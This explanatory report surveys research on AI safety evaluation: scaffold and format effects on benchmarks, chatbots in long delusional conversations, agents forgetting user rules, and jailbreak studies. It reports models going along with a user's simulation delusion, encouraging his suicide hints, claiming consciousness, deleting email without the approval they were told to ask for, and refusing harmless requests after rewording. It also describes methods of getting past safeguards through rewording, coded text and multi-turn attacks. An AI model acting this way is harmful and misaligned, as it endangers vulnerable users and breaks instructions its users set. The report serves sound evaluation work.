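Only four of the twelve changes are reliably within the 2-point margin. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ.

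The loss on BBQ comes from the questions that the passage does answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions with no answer in the passage, accuracy rose slightly. A critic told to look for bias apparently leads the model to say "I can't tell" when it can, and someone worried about prejudice might not count that as a loss of safety. The effect of a review step also depends heavily on its wording. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the instructions. Neutral instructions moved accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered it in all six, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, while aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score.

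Sycophancy shows how much an average over models can hide. These are the rates at which each model resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The same scaffold moved the scores of Opus and Llama 4 on the same questions in opposite directions, and Opus dropped from first place to third. Gringras excluded Gemini's results because an older Gemini model had answered these questions by mistake.

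To look for an explanation, Gringras later checked whether the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus repeated them for half of the questions and Llama 4 for a quarter. Opus resisted agreeing 46% of the time when it left them out, compared with 19% when it repeated them. Leaving them out might explain Llama 4's gain, because a worker that doesn't receive the user's opinions can't tailor its answer to them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the last call receives the user's opinions either way, and the questions on which a model repeats them may be harder to begin with.

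### How map-reduce changes the test

Suppose a passage mentions a man and a woman in a maths class, and the question asks which of them is bad at maths. The options are the man, the woman and "not enough information". In direct use, the model sees the third option beside the other two. Under map-reduce, something else happens:

1. The first call reads the whole question and splits it up. One sub-question might ask what the passage says about each person's ability.
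2. The workers receive the sub-questions without the three options.
3. Each worker writes a free-text answer. Its question is no longer multiple choice, and may no longer be the one the benchmark asked.
4. The last call receives the original question with its options, along with the workers' answers, and has to turn all this into one letter.

Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call, because some questions had none. The options reached the first worker in 0 of 150 cases, the second in 3 of 148, and the third in 5 of 125. The evaluator still sees a multiple-choice question go in and a letter come out, and so has no reason to suspect that most of the work was done on a different task.

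To find out how much this matters, Gringras gave the options back to every worker, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. These are the numbers of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

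Opus recovered about nine-tenths of its loss, GPT-5.2 two-fifths, and Llama 4 none. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery. A small comparison with DeepSeek had a similar result. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit that shows the workers the original question, lost only 4.

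So part of the 7.3-point drop comes from a change in the test. That part doesn't apply to a product whose users ask open questions, because there are no answer options to lose. The drop still matters, though, because DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers on BBQ's unanswerable questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%, and anyone who read those final answers would see more prejudice, whatever caused it. In the next experiment, models scored higher on BBQ when they answered freely from the start. The lower scores therefore seem to come from answering one question and then having to fit the result to another, not from open answers themselves.

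### Multiple choice against open answers

Gringras tested format separately, with 220 questions that five of the models answered in both forms. The safety benchmarks all scored higher with open answers, and two comparison tests did not:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
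| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57% to Opus's 42%, but Opus led with open answers, 75% to 60%. The scaffold in this experiment gave every worker the whole question and made almost no difference. The multiple-choice total was 772 correct out of 1,100 with or without it.

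Models may have scored better on the open questions because they behaved differently, because their answers were scored differently, or both, since the question format and the scoring method changed together. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by finding the letter, while a language model judged the open answers against a separate rubric for each benchmark. If a model hedges, the program may find no safe letter in an answer that the judge would accept.

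The comparison tests are weak evidence against the judge being lenient. A judge that was lenient about everything should have raised the MMLU score too, but that score fell. However, a judge can be lenient on sycophancy and strict on general knowledge, especially with different rubrics. The test of facts about AI also had only ten questions. A language model that audited 30 of the open BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts. Having people score both kinds of answer without knowing which was which would provide much better evidence, but Gringras has not yet done this.

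*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared judges and found that they agreed almost perfectly on how often models refuse harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990). They agreed much less on harmful compliance in borderline replies (0.356), which is where safety testers most need dependable judges.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) independently encountered the same difficulty in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They put 360 of BBQ's gender questions to three small models whose weights anyone can download. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased with open answers. However, the model that sorted the open answers put refusals, evasions and the occasional irrelevant reply in the same "unknown" category as a correct "the passage doesn't say", so some of the apparent improvement may be a model declining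 to commit to an answer. In a third format, models rated their agreement with a statement, and averages near zero hid strong stereotyped answers in both directions.

The format of a question about dangerous knowledge may affect the model's behaviour itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that a multiple-choice score can measure whether a model knows something hazardous without measuring whether it would refuse to explain it in an open conversation.

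Small scoring details can have large effects. While testing other scaffolds, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on the facts about AI. The scoring program had been counting the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, and fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. The study's headline figures have also changed. Gringras's earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, put the BBQ format gap at 16.2 points, while the October revision puts it at 4.8. The open-answer score is the same in both, so the whole change comes from the multiple-choice score. The earlier account also describes how government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got three different results, because they had set different length limits and extracted the answers differently.

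### Whether one number can summarise a model's safety

A buyer or regulator might want to average all these scores into one. Gringras checked whether such an average would rank models consistently, using a measure from educational testing called the generalizability coefficient:

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(error)]

Here σ²(model) is the variance between models that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds. The error term is the variance in the models' average scores that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. A G of 1 means that a different set of benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models the same way, and a G of 0 means that the ranking depends only on which set was used.

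Gringras estimates G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate is low mostly because models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, much as GPT-5.2 did in mpathic's tests on suicide and eating disorders. The interval is wide because the calculation uses only five models. An overall score could therefore be anything from worthless to quite good, so the estimate doesn't justify using one to approve a model. Gringras calculates that averaging over twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.51, which is still low for deciding whether to approve a model.

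The choice of scaffold can change a model's score a lot, even though it explains only 0.5% of the variation in the study's results. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold. The 0.5% figure can hide such differences because scaffold effects in opposite directions cancel out. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation, but scores naturally vary between benchmarks because some are harder than others.

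All four benchmarks measure what Gringras calls proxy properties: bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing and helping. Gringras did not test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, or whether they deliberately deceive, and format might matter more or less for those behaviors. The scaffolds were simple, without web search or memory, and agents that take real actions raise further problems. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus, but someone using different software still needs to confirm Opus's high scores.

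### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A tester can also keep the format and change only how a request is written. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 370 harmful requests from standard benchmarks in four ways: as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent the originals and all the rewrites to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

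On average, rewording the requests did little to make the models less safe. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a clear difference, and most of those were improvements. Only GPT-4o mini got clearly worse, by 5.9 points in Chinese. But the requests that drew harmful replies varied between versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to 14.9% of the original requests and to a smaller share of every reworded set, yet 27.8% of the requests drew a harmful reply in at least one version. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of requests drew a safe reply in the original wording but a harmful one in another version.

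More attempts usually produce more failures, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness set to zero. This produced no new failures, which suggests that the changes in wording caused the earlier ones. Rewording also made the models refuse between 6% and 18% of harmless requests that they had answered before. The average score therefore stayed fairly stable, even though the response to a particular request could change. That is reassuring about typical users, but much less so about those who rephrase a request after a refusal.

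Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, went well beyond ordinary rewording. They rewrote text in an artificial code that follows a fixed rule and loses no information. The models could not use it at first, so the researchers taught them, either by further training or with examples in the prompt. They then compared plain and coded versions of three ordinary tests, covering general knowledge, science and arithmetic, and of harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the largest change on any of the three ordinary tests, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

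| Model | Largest change in usefulness (points) | Harmful replies, plain text | Harmful replies, coded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, harmless training examples only | 3 | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 14 | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples in the prompt | 7 | 2.3% | 43.0% |

The strongest evidence is in the first row. Llama3-8B never saw a harmful example in the code and was about as useful in code as in plain text, yet it answered many requests in code that it still refused in plain text. The training for Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-4.1 mini included some harmful examples, which probably accounts for part of their failures. Some models also became less useful. Qwen's arithmetic collapsed in code, and Llama3-8B scored between 8 and 15 points lower on the plain versions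 of the ordinary tests after learning the code. Claude 4 Sonnet, which also learned from examples in the prompt, held up better than the others, with harmful replies rising from zero to 12%.

Safety training may therefore carry over less well than general ability to kinds of text it didn't cover. Translations and paraphrases are familiar to a large model, which could be why Zhou and colleagues found so little change on average. Before its extra training, GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful replies to coded requests, but it also got every ordinary question in code wrong. A tester who ran only the harmful requests would have given a perfect safety score to a model that couldn't read them.

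## Do the gains last through long conversations?

Most of the tests described so far use a single message or a short exchange, but some people talk to a chatbot every day for weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

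Unlike an attacker, such a user is not trying to get past the safeguards. Studies since then have found that long histories do make some models less safe but make others safer, and that the same model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

### How earlier text changes later replies

A chatbot's weights stay the same during a conversation, but the model writes each reply by predicting what should follow the text in its context, which includes its own earlier replies. If the context contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will probably translate the fourth into French. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it also affects tone, vocabulary and apparent beliefs.

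The same process can weaken safety. Suppose a user believes that strangers are sending him coded messages. If he mentions this in his first message, safety training makes the chatbot likely to express doubt. But if the context already contains forty replies in which the chatbot helped him decode the messages, another such reply fits the text much better than sudden doubt. Each one adds another example to the context and gives the user another reason to believe.

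*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models gave more weight to relevant context as it accumulated, sometimes enough to override patterns from training. The first version of ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words at a time, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out of its context. Some models can now use more than a million tokens (short pieces of text), and the start of a conversation can influence replies for weeks.

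But a long history also contains information about the user. A question about how to see less of one's family looks ordinary by itself but alarming after fifty messages about a secret mission. A model that uses those messages as evidence can respond more safely than one given only the question. We therefore can't tell from in-context learning whether a longer history will make a given model more or less safe.

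### One delusional conversation, five models

Nicholls and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by giving five models the same conversation history. To create it, one researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, then a current ChatGPT model. The role play drew on published cases and advice from psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. Over 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot went along with him. By turn 50, they were discussing his odd perceptions as possible signs of the simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping him keep a log of evidence, while Lee believed he could edit reality as its administrator.

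The researchers gave each model a new message from Lee, preceded by none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all 116. The model saw any earlier turns as its own conversation with him. Twelve of the sixteen test messages were used at all three lengths. In some of these, Lee wanted support for stopping his psychiatric medication, hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cutting off his family. The other four made sense only after the whole story, including one in which he hinted at suicide through metaphors.

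This produced 200 replies. Five answered a message that revealed the test, so they weren't scored. Raters with psychology training scored the other 195 from 0 to 3 on ten features, without knowing which model had written each reply. The Risk score averages four features: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI itself. The Safety score averages four others: questioning the delusion, showing concern, referring him to other people, and calming the conversation.

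| Model | Risk, all replies | Safety, all replies | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Riskiest model even with no history (1.65); no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 after 116 turns |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116; Safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
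| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns; Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 |

The averages for 116 turns include three messages that the researchers didn't use at the shorter lengths, so some of the change after turn 50 may come from harder questions. But in the significance tests, which used only the twelve messages common to all lengths, risk still rose for GPT-4o and Gemini and safety scores still improved for Claude and GPT-5.2 as the history grew.

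The gap in Risk between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 was 0.44 points with no conversation history and 1.46 points after 50 turns. The safety gain between these two OpenAI models was more than three times as large in the longer conversation, so a single-message test would have badly understated it.

With no conversation history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but after 116 turns it described itself as "an emergent mind". Gemini often tried to prevent harm without questioning the delusion. For example, it urged Lee to continue taking his mood stabilisers so that he could keep cataloguing glitches in the simulation. That argument works only while Lee accepts the model's account of the simulation. Grok answered Lee's hints about suicide with encouragement, and did so again in four of five repeat runs.

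GPT-5.2, by contrast, became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. With no conversation history, it suggested perceptual tests that Lee could use to check whether he lived in a simulation. After 50 turns, it refused to design such tests because his interpretations were becoming fixed and might put him at risk. Claude typically stopped the conversation, said that it was not Anima, admitted that it had fed the delusion and urged Lee to contact someone. But in one reply after 116 turns, it told him that his awakening was real while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers.

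Nicholls and colleagues think that GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok took their role from the conversation, whereas Claude and GPT-5.2 had a stable persona from training and used the conversation as evidence about Lee. They suggest that training a model in broad values is a better way to produce such a persona than training it on a list of forbidden acts. All five models told Lee to consult his prescriber about his medication, a well-publicised danger, but the three riskier models did badly in less familiar situations.

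The first part of this explanation fits the replies well. The part about training is speculative, since the researchers could not see how any of the companies trained their models. They also noticed that GPT-5.2 reused the same metaphors and phrases, which suggests that OpenAI may have trained it on this kind of conversation. If so, its good scores could come more from training on such conversations than from broad values, and might not carry over to a different kind of delusion.

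The experiment has other limits:

- None of the five models had written the replies in the transcript. Claude might never have let a conversation get that far, and a model may find it easier to notice that something is wrong in a strange transcript than in replies it has produced gradually. Nicholls and colleagues point out that real users do continue old conversations after a company has replaced the model, so a newer model can inherit an older one's mistakes.
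- There was only one scenario, and it became more extreme as it got longer. The effects of length and content are therefore mixed together.
- The researchers used the API without any system instructions, and usually collected one reply per condition. They didn't find out what happens when Lee argues back.
- Real delusional conversations can run to thousands of messages, far beyond 116 turns.

In their closing discussion, Nicholls and colleagues describe the safety gains as shown "under bounded conditions" and name some developments that could test them. Chatbots are getting longer memories, companies are designing them as companions, and they increasingly act on their own. The researchers expect each change to make a chatbot seem more like a person, which could deepen the trust that they think worsens delusions. They also worry that models acting independently may imitate the self-aware machines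 of science fiction and present themselves as having inner lives. They see no guarantee that today's safety architectures will keep working as chatbots combine these abilities.

That is a forecast, and the experiment didn't test companionship, autonomy or memory across sessions. Its closest test was to lengthen a single conversation, which made the two safer models even safer.

### Replaying real conversations

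A scripted character may differ from real people who develop delusions with a chatbot. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test from a group led by Stanford researchers, uses transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from their chatbot conversations. The researchers cut the transcripts into 589 extracts of up to 20 messages and replayed them to newer models.

For each user message in the replay, the model under test receives the original transcript up to that point and writes a reply. GPT-5.1 judges the reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The researchers then discard the reply, and the transcript for the next message contains the original chatbot's reply instead. Each result therefore shows how a model would respond if it took over the conversation at that point, but not how the conversation would have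 gone with that model from the start.

These are the shares of replies that showed two of the sixteen behaviours, in extracts chosen for each behaviour:

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
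| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is very large, and it appears in conversations with real people in trouble. But progress was uneven, as GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model that avoids one kind of harm may also fail to protect users. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion but hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

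The judge's verdicts are only a rough guide. In earlier validation, the scoring method agreed with human labels about 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.57), so small differences between models mean little. The OpenAI models were also judged by an OpenAI model, which could have favoured them.

Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, so Moore and colleagues checked the replay by running GPT-4o again on the same extracts. Its replies showed delusion-linked behaviours 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Romantic or other relationship-building behaviours fell from 67.0% to 36.0%, and help with harm from 11.7% to 6.7%.

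Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the extracts. Suppose a model endorses delusions in half of its replies, at random. If researchers pick the conversations where it did so, they will find a rate near 100% in the originals and about 50% when they rerun the same model. Moore and colleagues had deliberately picked harmful extracts, so they expected a lower rate on the rerun.

The rest of the drop may come from differences between the replay and the original product. ChatGPT may have had system instructions, memories of other conversations and many more earlier messages to draw on, and the users may have talked to a different version of GPT-4o. The replay leaves these out, so Moore and colleagues warn that it may underestimate how often such behaviours occur in real use.

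Comparing a new model's replay with the original transcripts therefore exaggerates the improvement. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% on delusion-linked behaviours, 70.6 points below the originals. But GPT-4o's own rerun was already 35.9 points below them, so about half of the apparent improvement occurs without switching to a newer model. It is fairer to compare the two replays, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, and the gain is still large. Even this comparison may make GPT-4o look slightly worse than it is, because the researchers selected extracts in which GPT-4o had already failed most of the time.

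Moore and colleagues also put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each extract. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The 41.1% figure covers only conversations with that many earlier messages, so the two sets of conversations aren't identical. In a separate analysis, the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown a behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusion-linked behaviours by about 4 points and relationship-building ones by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4.

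This seems to contradict the Lee experiment, where a longer history made GPT-5.2 safer, but the starting points were different. Lee's first 50 turns showed that he was in trouble, which wasn't clear from one message. GPT-5.4 started with up to 20 messages that usually made the trouble obvious, so more history added little useful evidence but many more examples of a chatbot playing along. Safety might therefore improve over the first part of a troubled conversation and then decline. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and conversations, but it would also explain why OpenAI saw its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

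### What OpenAI has reported since 2025

Two months after acknowledging the problem, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found the new model more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. OpenAI noted in a technical addendum that it had built its new mental health tests around cases its models didn't yet handle well, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

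In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains in long single conversations where the danger became clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

OpenAI gave no starting rates for these improvements. But if safe responses became 50% more common, they made up at most two-thirds of responses before the update, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. Both limits are far below the 95% reported seven months earlier. The most likely reason is that the later tests were different, focusing on requests that look dangerous only in light of much earlier messages. So a high score in "long conversations"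 is hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to detect in them.

### When a longer history of tasks helps

Length also matters when a model works as an *agent*, which means that it pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, with limited human supervision. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave agents 400 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud or violations of privacy, in simulated bank accounts, inboxes and other systems. Each request came after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks in the same session. These are some of the shares of requests that each model handled safely:

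| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4, 4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

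All seven models were least safe at the start, where agent safety tests usually put the harmful request. The weakest models gained most, and Llama-3.1-8B made most of its gain after a single task. The ordinary tasks had nothing to do with safety, but Sun and colleagues suggest that these tasks activate a more careful "agent persona". They also found that the models' internal activity shifted towards a pattern associated with safe actions, though this shift doesn't establish that a persona was activated.

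The researchers replaced either the user's requests or the agent's responses with other text to find out which part of the history mattered. The requests mattered more on average. Llama-3.3-70B gained 56 points over 20 tasks with real requests and random responses, but only 2 with random requests and real responses. Qwen3.5-9B, however, gained at least 20 points in both cases.

Models whose earlier responses had been replaced with random or merely agreeable ones did worse on ordinary tool tests, because they often stopped using their tools properly. Some of their extra safety may therefore have come from doing less overall. This doesn't explain the main result, because agents that had really completed the earlier tasks stayed about as capable as before. Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent do five to ten ordinary tasks before anyone uses it. They tested only open-weight models, whose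 parameters anyone can download, so it is unclear how much the leading commercial models would benefit.

### When a longer history hides a rule

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a different danger. A user asks an agent to tidy her inbox and to get her approval before deleting anything. They discuss other things, and later she asks it to carry on with the inbox. The test measures whether the agent still asks before deleting.

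The test, called SCARBench, has 103 such scenarios, each in four versions. The conversation between the two requests is either short or long, and the user either repeats the rule at the end or doesn't. The long conversations contain about 6,000 tokens of harmless text, a fifth of the length of Lee's. These are the shares of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, rule repeated | Long, not repeated |
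|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 reliably followed the rule in a long conversation when the user repeated it, and in a short conversation even without repetition. When it had to find the rule in a long history, it failed about one time in eight. The whole conversation, including the rule, still fit within the model's context window, so running out of room can't explain these failures.

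Shen and colleagues reduced rule violations with a program that stores each rule as the user states it, adds it back when a related task comes up, and checks the agent's actions before they take effect. With it, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in the test, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. A simple reminder in the prompt helped much less. For Qwen3.5-4B, the reminder lowered the rate of unsafe completions from 31.1% to 28.0%, while the full program lowered it to 1.9%.

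OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same weakness in the company's own agents, which remembered instructions less well on long runs. It also reports that training one model to remember instructions helped it behave as intended for longer. OpenAI concluded that tests should be as long as the tasks an agent will do in real use.

Long use adds risk even if a model doesn't get any worse. Shen and colleagues show that if each opportunity to break a rule carries a risk of at least ε, whatever has happened before, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is

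P ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the risk of a violation is 1% at each opportunity, the chance of at least one in 100 opportunities is at least 63%. A user who keeps talking to a chatbot for long enough can therefore be likely to see a violation even when the rate per reply is low. The risk builds up this way only if the risk at each opportunity doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly, so a reliable check before each action could prevent the build-up.

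The results of Sun and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues are compatible because the agents needed different information. In the first study, the agent only had to recognise a harmful request in the latest message. In the second, the latest message was harmless, and the danger depended on a rule from much earlier. Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested, became far better at avoiding harmful actions after 20 ordinary tasks, but broke unrepeated rules five times as often after a long conversation as after a short one. An agent that has been handling email all afternoon might therefore refuse to forward a colleague's private messages to a stranger, but then delete the user's own messages without asking her first, as she had told it to that morning.

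## Do safeguards hold against people who try to get past them?

Some users try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, unlike Lee, the role-played man who came to believe he was living in a simulation. When the chatbot refuses them, they can use the refusal to guess what caused it and then try something different.

Most safety benchmarks leave out users who try to get past safeguards. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) points out that two of the best-known, HarmBench and AILuminate, send one message and score one reply. AILuminate has plenty of hostile prompts, more than 43,000, but a score on a fixed list is an average over attempts written in advance, whereas an attacker needs only one attempt to work. If a model refuses 97% of the prompts on a list, someone who makes 50 independent attempts of the same quality has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

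Real attempts to get past safeguards are not independent. A model that refuses once tends to refuse again, which helps the defender, but the attacker learns something from each refusal. Public lists of attacks also become outdated, because developers can train their models on them while attackers move on to new methods. A low attack success rate on a fixed list therefore shows that a model resists those particular attempts. To find out how well it resists attackers who adapt, testers have to include such attackers in the evaluation.

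### Single prompts against sustained attacks

Conley and Chang, who work at Cisco, ran both kinds of test on 15 commercial models and published the results in May 2026. Each model received 2,006 single hostile prompts. The researchers also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker could adjust each message in light of the last reply. The table shows attack success rates for the eight models whose two results differed by more than 15 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which did best on single prompts:

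| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34 |
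| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −35 |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded 12% to 16% of the time against the other six models, which were four more Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4.

The single-turn scores would badly mislead a buyer choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite. Attackers using single prompts succeeded twelve times as often against Nova 2 Lite as against GPT-5.4, but in conversations they succeeded three times as often against GPT-5.4.

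Sustained attacks surprisingly worked less often than single messages against all three Nova models, perhaps partly because the two tests asked for different things. The single prompts succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories included murder and bomb threats, and their success rates ranged from 4% to 61%. A model that readily produces profanity but usually refuses to help with violence could do much better in the second test without being any better at resisting persistence. The increases are uncertain for the same reason, because the changes in the table combine the effect of a longer attack with the effect of different requests. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative and do not claim to have isolated a cause.

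The reported margins of error are probably too narrow as well. They were calculated as though every attack were independent, but the attacks come from 1,456 conversations, with about five attacks in each. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins could be up to twice as wide. That would make the ranking among the Claude models less certain, but it could not explain GPT-5.4's rise from 3% to 25%.

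An attack's success depended far more on the model than on the style of attack. Conley and Chang sorted the attacks into five broad approaches, whose average success rates were all between 20% and 30%. Within each approach, the success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points. The model's settings also mattered, and turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%. A higher reasoning setting had similarly made Gemini 3 Pro less willing to persuade people to commit crimes. A company that builds a product on Grok might turn reasoning off to save money, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

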